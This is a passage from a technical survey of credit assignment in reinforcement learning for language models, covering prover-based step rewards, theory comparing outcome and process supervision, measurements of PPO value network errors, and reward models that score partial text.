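A very strong prover is no better, since it succeeds from almost any partial solution. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with provers that sample K completions from the policy and keep a correct one if there is one. If the policy succeeds from a state with probability q, such a prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. When two possible next steps leave the policy with chances of 0.2 and 0.4, the gap between them is 0.2 for the policy itself, 0.28 for a prover with K = 4, and less than 0.001 for one with K = 32.

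In their theorem, the guaranteed improvement from an update grows with the variance of the prover's advantages across the steps the policy might take, and shrinks when the prover and the policy rank those steps very differently. A prover weaker than the policy can therefore be useful, as long as it does well after some of the policy's steps and badly after others.

The experiments fit this account. Setlur and colleagues trained Google's 2-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models on competition mathematics. When they used the scores to guide a search with the smallest model, K = 4 gave a better prover than K = 2 or K = 32. The 27-billion model gained more from the 9-billion prover than from serving as its own prover. In reinforcement learning, the smallest model was the best prover for both the 2-billion and the 9-billion policy. Adding its advantages raised accuracy by more than 7% over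 training on final answers alone and used about a sixth as many samples. The policies outperformed their provers within a few updates, but the fixed step scores continued to help.

Jia and colleagues present their theorem as a guarantee for this approach, but it applies to a policy that maximises the total advantage. Crediting each step separately can favour the worse branch, as their two-branch example shows. The advantage of the first action is 0 for the better branch and 1/2 for the worse one. Once the policy has learned the better second actions, the effective scores of the two branches are 1 and 2/3 + α/2, so any α above 2/3 favours the worse branch. The prover and the policy rank the branches in opposite orders, and Setlur and colleagues warn about this disagreement in their theorem. Their step scores are a way to explore faster, but they can also change which policy training favours.

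### Recovering step rewards from totals

A developer may not need step scores at all. Suppose the developer has n attempts, each labeled only with its total reward. Jia and colleagues fit a model r̂ that assigns a reward to every step so that the sums match the observed totals as closely as possible. For any policy π, they bound the difference between the return the model predicts and the real one, up to a constant factor:

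$$\left|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)\right|\lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here 𝓡 is the set of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. δ is the probability that the bound fails. C(π) is the *coverage* coefficient, the largest ratio of how often π takes a given action in a given state to how often the policy that produced the data does. Once the model has filled in the missing rewards, any algorithm designed for step rewards can use the data.

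The proof shows that shared states mostly prevent a model that matches every total from assigning the rewards badly, for example by giving too much to early steps and too little to late ones. Suppose two different beginnings lead to the same state, and either of two endings can follow. If the model gets all four totals right, its error must be the same for both beginnings, and its error on both endings must be exactly the opposite. It can move a constant amount of reward from one half to the other, but it can't make one beginning look better than the other when they are equal.

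The bound is polynomial in the number of steps, which can still mean many attempts. For one existing algorithm with H steps, the guarantee requires H³ times as many attempts with totals as with step rewards, or 8,000 times as many for 20 steps. These are upper limits, and Jia and colleagues leave open how much of the gap is real. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) puts the advantage of process supervision much lower, at about 6.7 times fewer examples for a 20-step chain and 21.7 times fewer for 100 steps.

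### Coverage is hard to achieve for text

Suppose a task has 20 steps with two possible actions at each, and the data come from a policy that chooses at random. A new policy always takes one particular action. If the state records only the step number, the new policy takes that action at each step twice as often as the data policy, so C is 2. The data policy produces the full sequence of 20 actions about once in a million attempts. The proof's bound depends on the 2 and not on the million, even though each label describes a whole attempt.

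When a model writes text, the last state contains all the earlier choices, so C is also about a million. Different beginnings never lead to the same state, so the argument about shared states does not apply. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this case coverage of states and actions essentially becomes coverage of whole attempts. Even a slight change in the policy can make C large. If an update raises the probability of each token in a 1,000-token text by 1%, the model will write that text about 21,000 times as often.

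Guarantees for step feedback typically depend on the same C, so for text both kinds of guarantee are weak. Jia and colleagues conclude that any observed advantage of process supervision probably comes from limitations of current algorithms. Their theorem gives little support for that conclusion for text, because step feedback might do much better there than its worst-case guarantee. A reward model trained on many marked steps can learn a general rule for what makes a step good and apply it to states outside its training data.

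Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) proved in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that such a gap can be exponential for an agent that gathers its own data as it learns. When good coverage is possible, final results are again sufficient up to polynomial factors. But they constructed two-step tasks, with rewards that depend on d unknown numbers, where the number of attempts needed grows roughly as d² with step rewards and exponentially in d with only totals.

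Chen and colleagues also showed that the method for a fixed dataset can fail for an agent that explores. If the agent first fits a reward model to the totals and then uses it to choose where to explore, a wrong model can prevent it from collecting the data that would correct the error. Their algorithm avoids this by fitting the rewards and the values together.

### How far back a final result can reach

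Emadi asks how many final results it takes to determine whether an early step was good. The analysis tracks a simplified state, such as the claims an argument has established, and ignores wording. Later steps repair some errors and introduce others, so the difference between a good and a bad early step fades as the work continues. Let η be the largest share of that difference that can survive one more step, as measured by a statistic called χ²-divergence, and let Δ² be the size of the difference just after the step in question. If k steps remain, a test based on final results needs at least

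$$n\ge\frac{(1-e)^2}{\eta^{k}\,\Delta^{2}}$$

attempts, where e is the highest acceptable sum of the test's two error rates (false alarms and misses). The bound applies when the difference left at the end is small.

Suppose an argument is either on track or off track, and each later step has a 10% chance of switching it to the other state, so η = 0.64. A good early step always leaves the argument on track, and a bad one does so half the time, so Δ² = 1. After 20 more steps, the argument is on track 50.6% of the time if the early step was good and 50% of the time if it was bad. Telling the good step from the bad one with a total error of 0.1 takes at least 6,100 attempts with 20 steps remaining, and at least about 46 million with 40.

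Solving the formula for distance gives what Emadi calls the *critical horizon*, the greatest distance from the end at which a given number of results could still show whether a step was good. With Δ² = 0.1 and a million results, the critical horizon is about 110 steps if η is 0.9 and 32 steps if η is 0.7. Doubling the number of results adds fewer than seven steps, even when η is 0.9.

Sampling more completions from each prefix has the same slow effect. Emadi also argues that correlation between those completions limits their benefit to that of a few independent ones. This limit applies to averages over many prefixes but not to the estimated value of a single prefix, because completions that a model samples separately from the same prefix are independent given that prefix.

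An overseer can avoid these problems without scoring every step. In the 40-step example, a reliable check halfway through leaves no step more than 20 steps from feedback and cuts the minimum number of attempts from 46 million to about 6,100. If every step blurs the signal equally, spacing the checks evenly gives the best result in the worst case.

### Why the two theories disagree

Emadi attributes the disagreement with Jia and colleagues to coverage. If a proof needs 100 sound steps and the policy that generated the data gets each step right 90% of the time, only about one attempt in 37,600 is sound throughout, whereas a perfect policy always produces a sound proof. C is therefore at least 37,600 and grows exponentially with proof length, so the polynomial guarantee is of little use.

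The on-track example differs from the theorem of Jia and colleagues because of what the learner can observe, not because of coverage. In the example, the data include each sound step from an on-track state in at least 45% of attempts, so C is only about 2.2 for a policy that always makes sound steps. But Emadi's test uses only the final results, while the learner in the theorem also sees the states in between and can tell when two attempts have reached the same one. Such a learner could measure how often a single step moves the argument on or off track, and use that to work out the effect of a step 40 places back. For text, however, recognising whether an argument is on track is the same judgement that an overseer of intermediate steps would supply.

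The two results also address different problems, since Emadi's bound is about identifying a good step and Jia and colleagues want a policy with a high return. A step that changes the final success rate from 50% to 50.6% is hard to identify, but getting it wrong also barely lowers the return. The step becomes important once the later steps improve. If the chance of switching falls from 10% to 1%, the same early step raises the success rate from 50% to 83%, and a small number of final results is enough to identify it. A model trained on outcomes could therefore learn the late steps first and the early ones afterwards. Someone who relies on the reasoning itself would still want to know about an invalid early step, however little it affects the answer.

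### When final answers are enough to teach the steps

Two studies of simplified language models describe conditions under which outcome supervision teaches good intermediate steps. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) considers a model that chooses one of several fixed skills at each step and trains only on attempts with correct answers. Training makes a skill more likely at a given step if the model has a higher chance of reaching a correct answer when it uses that skill there than when it doesn't, and less likely if the chance is lower.

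If the correct skill has a clear advantage at every step, the number of training rounds needed grows only with the square of the solution's length. Without that advantage, training can take exponentially long or settle on a worse sequence of skills. The ratio depends on the model's current ability to finish the work. In the fractions problem, the ratio for the split with the wrong sign is about 2.3 (0.7 against 0.3), so outcome supervision would reinforce that false step. Barzilai and colleagues prove that a poor starting model can prevent training from finding even very simple correct sequences.

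Easier problems can supply the missing signal. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The model is given the links of two separate chains and a starting point, and must name the last point on the chain that contains the starting point. It gets a reward only for the right endpoint, so a model that goes back and forth before arriving could get the same reward as one that follows the links directly.

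With enough training examples that start near the end of a chain, the model provably learns to follow the links one at a time, and this method also works on longer chains. Without such examples, learning becomes infeasible as the chains grow, and even an exponentially long training run leaves the model's behaviour almost unchanged. Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained Qwen language models on mathematics problems, and the results supported the importance of easy examples.

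## Measurements: how wrong learned value estimates are on partial solutions

The guarantees above assume exact values or limit how wrong the scores may be. In practice, developers often estimate values with a value network, and researchers can check its predictions by sampling many completions from the same partial solution. The harm from an error depends on how the training method turns values into credit.

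### How PPO gives credit to each token

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a common reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a value network alongside the policy. In each round, the policy generates a batch of attempts, a checker or reward model scores each finished attempt, and the value network predicts the value of every prefix. PPO uses the scores and predictions to estimate the advantage of each token. It then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on how far one update can move the policy. Training on the same attempts shifts the value network's predictions towards the actual results.

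PPO usually estimates advantages with *generalised advantage estimation* (GAE). Write V̂ for the value network's prediction, r_t for the reward at token t, and n for the number of tokens still to come after it:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{n}(\gamma\lambda)^{l}\,\delta_{t+l}$$

Each δ is the change in the predicted prospects over one token, plus any reward. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later changes count towards the current token's credit. Language-model training normally has no discounting (γ = 1) and a single reward R at the end, so the sum becomes

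$$\hat A_t=\lambda^{n}R+(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lambda^{k-1}\hat V(s_{t+k})-\hat V(s_t)$$

At λ = 1 the middle term vanishes and the credit is R − V̂(s_t), so the prediction is only a baseline. In the fractions problem, the false split raised the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7, and the common denominator lowered it to 0.3. With an exact baseline of 0.5, the split's credit is 0.5 when the attempt succeeds and −0.5 when it fails, which averages to its true advantage of 0.2. The common denominator's credit averages −0.2.

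If the value network predicts 0.1 instead of the correct 0.5, the averages become 0.6 and 0.2, which are still 0.4 apart. The probabilities of the possible next steps add up to 1, so giving every step the same extra credit doesn't change the average update. A bad baseline therefore makes the updates noisier without biasing them.

When λ is below 1, a step's credit also depends on the predictions for later states. Suppose the value network rates the state after the common denominator at 0.8 instead of 0.3. With λ = 0, the credit for that step is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so training makes a bad step more likely. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) calculate in *VAPO* that with λ = 0.95, a common default, a final reward 100 tokens away has a direct weight of only about 0.006. Predictions for the states in between carry the other 99.4% of the weight.

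Errors in the state scores cancel in potential-based shaping, but not in GAE with λ below 1. In GAE, the loss on leaving an overrated state comes one token after the gain on entering it, so the loss gets less weight.

The choice of λ can greatly affect how well PPO performs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared PPO with GRPO, which has no value network, on the MATH set of competition problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 but came close to it at λ = 1.

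### Checking the value network against rollouts

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train DeepSeekMath, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on MATH, and estimated the true value at each reasoning step from 256 rollouts. They counted the value network's prediction as correct if it came within 0.05 of that estimate. The network's accuracy started low and rose to only about 65%.

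Some of the misses come from sampling noise in the reference values. When the true value is 0.5, an estimate from 256 rollouts is off by more than 0.05 about 11% of the time. But sampling noise cannot explain why the value network often gave high values to nearly hopeless states and low values to promising ones.

The value network was worse at comparing steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same state and checked whether the network gave its highest prediction to the best one. For most of training, it did so only slightly more often than the one in five expected by chance.

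The network's errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Estimates from a few rollouts became more accurate there because the outcome was increasingly settled, so the later states were not inherently harder to judge. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data closely enough for the network to rely on memory, while later steps are more varied.

This value network was well trained by the usual check, since its predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variance in value across the tasks. A network can achieve this by learning which problems and attempts are likely to succeed, without learning which step in an attempt determined whether it succeeded.

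The "true" value in these tests is the success rate of the policy's own completions, so the value network's target changes as the policy improves. Almost all the direct measurements come from open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, working on mathematics problems with checkable answers.

### Replacing predictions with fresh rollouts

The remedy in *VinePPO* is to drop the value network, sample nine completions from each step of every training attempt, and credit each step with the change in their average result. These averages are noisy but have no systematic error, even with one completion per state. On the same accuracy test they scored 70% to 90%. (Nine completions can never give an estimate within 0.05 of 0.5, so scores this high suggest that most states were close to certain success or certain failure.)

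The PPO runs in this comparison used λ = 1, the best setting in the researchers' search, so the value network's errors could add only noise. Replacing the network still helped. The 7-billion-parameter model reached PPO's best accuracy on MATH in 2.8 times fewer updates. Each update took nearly twice as long, but the total time was about a third shorter. A model with 1.1 billion parameters needed a third of the time PPO took.

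These solutions were at most 1,024 tokens long, and the method needs much more compute for longer ones. With nine completions from each of ten equal steps, the policy generates about 50 times as much text for the estimates as for the solution itself. Doubling a solution's length roughly doubles the number of steps and also doubles the length of each completion, so the amount of generated text grows roughly with the square of the solution's length.

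### Why predictions stay flat within a solution

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a value network can pass the usual check and still rank steps badly. The researchers compared the network's predictions with rollouts at 19 points in each solution from a 4-billion-parameter model. The true value often rose or fell sharply while the prediction barely moved. As training went on, the predictions separated successful attempts from failed ones more accurately but varied less within each attempt.

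Part of the cause is the value network's training target. At λ = 1, every prefix in an attempt has the same target, the final result R. If the network's predictions for the T prefixes are v₁ to v_T, with mean v̄, its average squared error is

$$(R-\bar v)^2+\operatorname{Var}(v_1,\ldots,v_T)$$

The last term is the variance of the predictions, so it penalises any change in them within the attempt. If many attempts shared a prefix, their different results would pull its prediction towards the true value. But a long prefix almost never comes up twice, so the network has to infer its value from other texts. Li and colleagues also point out that neighbouring prefixes differ by one token, so training on all of them repeats nearly the same adjustment many times.

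Their fix is to train the value network only at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each attempt, plus a point near the end of long ones. This reduced the error in how predictions varied within a solution by 36%, 11% and 21% at the first three points. The policy's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 37.6% to 45.6%, and from 48.5% to 50.5% with a model twice the size. Three randomly placed points gave the smaller model 36.6%, slightly worse than ordinary PPO, so using fewer points is not enough by itself.

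### Predicting the wrong direction

A flat prediction could still move slightly in the right direction at each step. Wang, Li and colleagues tested this in *TPPO* (October 2026) with an 8-billion-parameter model. They estimated the chance of success at each of nine points in a solution by sampling 128 completions, then checked whether the value network correctly predicted a rise or a fall between neighbouring points. It was right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. In one solution, the false claim that x = 0 was the only answer cut the chance of success by 0.992, while the network predicted a rise of 0.036.

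Even a perfect network would miss the direction of some of these changes, because 128 completions are too few to measure it reliably when the change is small. But in a separate test with a fixed policy, ordinary value networks got the direction right only about 51% of the time, even when the change was larger than its standard error.

Wang and colleagues redesigned the value network so that it predicts changes directly. Their starting point is Bayes' rule, written in terms of the odds of success, V/(1 − V):

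$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})}-\log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)}=\log\frac{P(a_t\mid s_t,\text{success})}{P(a_t\mid s_t,\text{failure})}$$

A token that is twice as common in attempts that succeed as in those that fail therefore doubles the odds of success, for example raising the chance from 1/2 to 2/3. The new network outputs one number per token and adds these numbers to get the log-odds. It still learns only from final results, so each number may not match the true change in log-odds.

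With a fixed policy, this raised accuracy on the clearer changes only from 51.1% to 53.9%. Yet policies trained with the new value network averaged higher scores than PPO on mathematics tests, by 7.0 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter model. A 9-billion-parameter model also gained 7 points on coding tests. Training used λ = 1, where the value network supplies only a baseline, so much of the gain probably came from a less noisy baseline rather than from finding the steps that mattered.

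Wang and colleagues also report that the sign of the estimated advantage matched a rollout-based reference 15 to 20 percentage points more often than with PPO. This is weak evidence of better credit assignment within a solution, because the sign of R − V̂ depends only on the final result whenever V̂ is between 0 and 1. The estimated and reference signs can therefore disagree only if a prediction falls outside that range or every rollout from a state had the same result.

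Value networks may still be good at predicting whether an unfinished attempt will succeed. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that, in mathematics tests with one family of 4-billion-parameter models, a well-pretrained value network scored cut-off attempts about as accurately as complete ones. Predicting success requires telling good attempts from bad ones, which is easier than finding the step responsible for the outcome.

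### When the value network starts as a reward model

Errors are more dangerous when λ is below 1 and the value network starts out badly wrong. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with two common defaults, λ = 0.95 and a value network that begins as a copy of a reward model. The policy's answers soon became much shorter, and its accuracy fell.

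A reward model that learns to score complete responses tends to give unfinished text a low score because it is incomplete. When the model serves as a value network, its predictions rise as the text gets longer, even if the chance of success stays the same. GAE counts each rise as credit. Suppose the prediction rises by 0.001 per token in this way. With λ = 0.95, GAE adds up roughly 20 tokens' worth of rises for a token far from the end, giving it about 0.02 of unearned credit. A token five places from the end gets about 0.005.

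Yuan and colleagues found this pattern in their own run, with the largest positive errors on the earliest tokens. They argue that these errors lead the policy to favour early tokens over later ones, and so to write less. Position alone can't fully explain the shortening, because an unearned bonus given equally to every possible next token doesn't favour any of them. The bonus is probably larger for a token that moves towards a final answer than for one that starts another check, because moving towards an answer makes the text look more complete.

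A low λ also makes these errors hard to correct. If the value network's training targets use λ = 0.95, the target for an early token consists almost entirely of the network's later predictions rather than the real result.

Yuan and colleagues made two changes. Before reinforcement learning begins, they train the value network on the results of the frozen policy's attempts. They then use λ = 1 for the value network's targets and a lower λ for the policy's credit. Errors in the predictions for later states still cause bias, because those predictions remain in the policy's credit. Yuan and colleagues write that using an arbitrary value function in this way adds no bias, but their derivation removes only the baseline.

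*VAPO* keeps both changes and makes the policy's λ depend on the length ℓ of the response:

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{0.05\,\ell}$$

For 10,000 tokens this gives 0.998, and a reward 100 tokens away has a direct weight of 0.82 instead of 0.006. Halfway through the response, the reward's direct weight is still below 0.0001. Most of a long solution therefore gets its credit from the value network's predictions, so the method works only if those predictions are good.

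Both teams removed individual changes to see how much each contributed. The table gives the percentage of AIME competition problems solved. The columns are not comparable with each other, because *VAPO* makes four further changes to PPO and the experiments by Yuan and colleagues used a shorter length limit.

| Version | Yuan and colleagues | *VAPO* |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Without pretraining the value network | – | 11 |
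| Without separate λ settings | 29.4 | 33 |
| Without a length-dependent λ | – | 45 |
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |
| GRPO | 35.8 | 47 |

The 29.4 may not measure the effect of the decaying signal. Yuan and colleagues report the same score for λ = 1 in both places, and the scores on a second test also match, so the two rows may describe the same setting. If so, the drop would come from noisier policy updates.

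Their best result used λ = 0.99 for the policy, and 0.95 scored nearly as well at 41.3. DeepSeek-AI, by contrast, had found λ = 1 much better than 0.95. A likely reason is the quality of the value network. Once its predictions are reasonably good, relying on them reduces noise by more than it adds bias.

The large gains over plain PPO also depend on how poorly the baseline was set up. When Wang and colleagues compared VAPO with PPO at λ = 1, VAPO scored 32.0% and PPO scored 34.6% on the 4-billion-parameter model, and the two were almost level on the larger model.

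### Giving every token the same credit

GRPO avoids these errors by not using a value network. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons. A value network is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. Predicting the final reward from a partial response is also inherently hard, especially when the model may later revise or contradict what it has written.

The drawback is that a valid step in a failed attempt gets the same blame as the mistake. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps barely change the chance of success, so most tokens get credit or blame for a result they hardly affected. These errors average out over many attempts because the same valid steps also appear in successful ones, but they make learning noisier.

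In *GRPO-λ*, Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025) point out that GRPO's baseline also becomes less accurate for later tokens, because the group's average result estimates the value of the original prompt. They add GAE-style weights to GRPO without a value network. The weights depend only on a token's position, not on the quality of the step, but they still raised the average score on five mathematics tests by more than 3 points.

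Value can also be estimated from the policy's own activations. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) does this and reports better overall results than PPO with λ = 1 on two models. It suggests that a separate value network may fall behind as the policy changes, which adds noise to the advantages.

How much accuracy is lost by using uniform credit depends on the value network it is compared with. In experiments by Li and colleagues, GRPO, which assigns uniform credit, averaged 39.3% on mathematics with the smaller model and ordinary PPO averaged 37.6%, so the usual value network did not help. PPO with a value network trained at three or four points per attempt beat GRPO by 6.3 percentage points. With the larger model, ordinary PPO beat GRPO by 0.6 percentage points and the improved version beat it by 2.6.

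## Measurements: reward models scoring half-written text and half-made images

A value network learns from attempts by the policy it evaluates. Most reward models learn only from finished answers, but developers sometimes use them on unfinished ones because this requires no new labels or rollouts. A common use is guided generation, where a language model generates several continuations and keeps the one whose prefix the reward model scores highest.

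### What training on finished answers leaves open

Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt x, with a label for which answer is better. If r is the score, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one, training minimises the *Bradley–Terry loss*:

$$L_{\text{BT}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The function σ turns a gap between two scores into a probability, so a gap of 0 gives 0.5 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that only complete answers appear in this formula. They prove that a model can therefore minimise the loss and still give a prefix any score. In their example, the model gives 0 to every prefix and the right score once the last token arrives. That model would provide no guidance during generation until the last token.

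The theorem describes what the loss permits, but real reward models may score prefixes better than the loss requires. A network scores prefixes with the same weights it uses for finished answers, so some of what it learned about finished answers should also apply to prefixes.

People can't easily supply the missing labels. Rashid and colleagues say that annotators find partial texts hard to compare and that most preference datasets contain no such comparisons. They don't measure how hard the task is.

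### Do early scores predict final ones?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, sampled five answers per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored them with the reward model ArmoRM. Scores for the first 100 tokens had a correlation of 0.81 with scores for the full answers.

The correlation of 0.81 overstates how reliable partial scores are, for two reasons. Some answers were shorter than 100 tokens, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so their "partial" and final scores came from the same text. The correlation also pools answers to different prompts. A reward model may give low scores to almost any answer to an awkward question, which raises the correlation but doesn't help anyone choose between two drafts answering the same question. If the prompt accounted for 81% of the variance in both scores and the rest was unrelated noise, the correlation would still be 0.81. The paper doesn't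 report a correlation for answers to the same prompt.

Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller test in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, using 50 prompts and answers of up to 128 tokens in blocks of 32. The correlation between partial and final scores rose from 0.51 after the first block to 0.97 after the third. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, rose from 0.42 to 0.84, so partial and final scores put about 71% of pairs of answers in the same order after one block and 92% after three. After three blocks the reward model has seen 96 of at most 128 tokens, so the 0.97 comes largely from scoring the same text twice. The 0.51 is more informative about early judgement, though again the paper gives no separate figure for drafts of the same answer.

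Even weak early scores can be worth using. Quamar and colleagues ran a guided search with 120 candidate blocks per answer and varied how these were spread over the four positions. With Llama-3.1-8B, a search that tried 64 candidates for the first block, then 32, 16 and 8, beat unguided answers 81% of the time, according to a GPT-4.1 judge. An even split won 76% of the time and the reverse order 73%. Scores for the first block are the least reliable, but the candidates also differ most at that position. The variance of their scores fell by more than 75% between the first block and the fourth. The reverse order was best for only one of the eight models on this dataset.

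### Two drafts of the same answer

In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well ordinary reward models judge unfinished answers. They took pairs of chatbot replies from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences, and cut both replies in each pair to the same length. The reward models scored the opening of the preferred reply higher 57% of the time at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens, compared with 50% for guessing.

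Complete answers in this dataset are also hard to rank. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (Nath, Slack and colleagues, 2024) reports 68.2% accuracy on them for an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that scoring 50 tokens improves on guessing by about half as much as scoring a complete answer.

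Xie and colleagues also asked GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, as stand-ins for people, which prefix was better. The two models picked the eventual winner's prefix less than 45% of the time when prefixes were 5 tokens long, and less than 65% of the time at 50 tokens. Ties counted as misses, which may explain the result below 50%. The ordinary reward models agreed with these two judges more than 65% of the time at every length, so they agreed more with the judges' opinion of the prefix than with the label on the finished answer.

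This disagreement doesn't show that either judgement is wrong, because an opening can read well without leading to a good answer. The remark by Rashid and colleagues about human annotators also remains untested here, because two language models are an imperfect substitute for people.

Scores are easier to check in mathematics, because the final answer is right or wrong. Nath and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model generally got better at separating correct from incorrect solutions as it saw more of each solution, but with sudden drops. They trained another model so that its internal representation of any point in a good solution resembled those of later points in the same solution and differed from those of points in a bad one. Its accuracy rose more steadily. On the MATH problems, they used these representations to discard unpromising solutions before a majority vote over 50 samples.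 This raised accuracy from 55.6% to 59.6%, and stopping each discarded solution when it first looked unpromising would have saved more than half of the tokens.

### When to ask for a score

Where the text breaks off also affects the score. In *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the fact that a language model's next-token probabilities are usually concentrated on a few tokens in the middle of a phrase and more spread out at the start of a new one. Their system scores the text when the spread passes a threshold. On HH-RLHF, an ordinary reward model was more accurate at these breaks than at fixed-length cuts, and its scores followed the final score more closely.

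A likely reason is that the reward model was trained on complete texts. A reply that breaks off at "this medicine is not" doesn't resemble any of them, and the next word could reverse its meaning.

Waiting for a full stop worked about as well as the uncertainty rule. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, GPT-4 rated the full-stop answers 7.80 out of 10 and the uncertainty-rule answers 7.66, but the full-stop version called the language model 880 times per answer instead of 568. Judging a complete thought seems to matter more than how its end is detected. An overseer should therefore wait until the end of a sentence or step, even if that means fewer judgements.

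An overseer should also compare drafts of similar length, because Li and colleagues found that longer prefixes score higher on average. Their system raises its acceptance threshold as the text grows. A training method that rewarded every rise in such a score would partly reward length, the same problem Yuan and colleagues found in value networks that start as reward models.

### Labels copied from the finished answer

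One remedy is to train the reward model on prefixes. Rashid and colleagues label each prefix of a winning answer as better than the losing answer's prefix of the same length. With unlimited data, the gap between two prefix scores then gives the probability that the first answer beats the second, averaged over the ways such answers continue in the dataset. The score therefore estimates a prefix's value, assuming that whoever wrote the dataset's answers also finishes this one.

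Their lemma extends this to prefixes of different lengths, but the loss does not support that extension. Training compares only prefixes of equal length, so adding 10 to the score of every 50-token prefix would leave every comparison unchanged. The trained model can rank two drafts of equal length, but a rise in one draft's score from token 40 to token 50 does not necessarily mean that the draft improved.

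Xie and colleagues add a check on the copied labels. Their method, SP-PRM, has four steps:

1. Cut the preferred and the rejected answer at the same random points, about five per pair on average, and copy the label to each pair of prefixes.
2. Score both prefixes with a reference reward model trained on complete answers, and discard the pair if that model prefers the loser's prefix.
3. Give more weight to pairs on which the reference model is confident. A pair with a gap of 3 points counts about 3.6 times as much as a near-tie.
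4. Train the new reward model on the remaining pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

After this training, agreement with the final label at 50 tokens rose from about 60% to about 65%. At 5 tokens it was above 55%, which was no clear improvement on the original 57%. Xie and colleagues then used the scores to guide Llama-3-8B in chunks of 30 tokens. The guided answers won or tied against unguided ones 70.3% of the time, compared with 66.0% for answers guided by the ordinary reward model.

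Retraining on copied labels without the reference model lowered the result to 62.0%, worse than no retraining. In one example, the guided model wrote a recipe that degenerated into repeated single words. The reference model prevents this by keeping only the pairs where the better-looking opening also led to the better answer. This filtering also discards the misleading openings, where a forecast would be most useful.

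Guidance from an ordinary reward model can be worse than none. On grade-school mathematics, using one to score every token lowered the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model from 54.0% to 45.5%. Scoring every token with SP-PRM gave 52.5%, still below the unguided model. With 30-token chunks, the ordinary reward model raised accuracy to 57.5% and SP-PRM raised it to 61.0%. Better prefix scores are probably only part of the explanation. SP-PRM also raised accuracy from 50.5% to 61.0% when the reward model only chose among eight finished solutions, so the additional training on mathematics must have helped as well.

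### Training the score to forecast itself

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, ties the score of each prefix to the final score of the same answer, a method called temporally coherent reward modelling. Write r_k for the score after token k and r_K for the score of the finished answer. Training adds two penalties to the usual loss, for both answers in a pair:

$$L=L_{\text{BT}}+0.01\sum_{k<K}\left(r_k-\bar r_K\right)^2+0.1\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(r_{k-1}-\bar r_k\right)^2$$

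The bar marks a score that training treats as a fixed target, so each penalty moves the earlier score towards the later one. The first penalty pulls every prefix score towards the final score. Many endings can follow a prefix, so the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average of their final scores. The second penalty pulls each score towards the next one, which discourages jumps on words that carry little information.

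A value network can learn from the same two kinds of target, but here the final result is the reward model's score for the finished output, so a prefix score can at best predict that score, including its errors. Unlike training on copied labels, this method determines the level of the scores at each length, because every prefix of an output has to predict the same final score.

Nikulkov trained reward models on about 72,000 preference pairs and tested them on 8,000 others. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, measured halfway through the answers and at the end.

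| Base model | Ordinary, halfway | Coherent, halfway | Ordinary, finished | Coherent, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0 | 63.5 | 83.9 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3 | 57.6 | 86.5 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0 | 74.3 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 | 84.7 | 92.6 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1 | 88.9 | 93.5 | 93.6 |

Most of the ordinary models ranked finished answers well but scored close to chance on half-written ones. The new training helped the larger models most and barely hurt performance on finished answers. However, the penalty weights must be set carefully. In a separate test with only the first penalty, raising its weight to 1 cut accuracy on finished answers from 92.6% to 72.8%.

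The 88.9% may overstate how well the model would judge work in progress. The test cuts each answer at its own midpoint, so the longer answer also has the longer prefix. Prefix length is therefore a clue to the final length, and this clue isn't available while an answer is still being written.

Accuracy also depends on the data. A Llama model with this training was 84.6% accurate halfway through answers from its own dataset, but 71.1% on a second dataset and 58.0% on HH-RLHF. Its accuracy on finished answers fell similarly, from 92.1% to 75.4% and 62.6%, so the weakness is not specific to unfinished answers.

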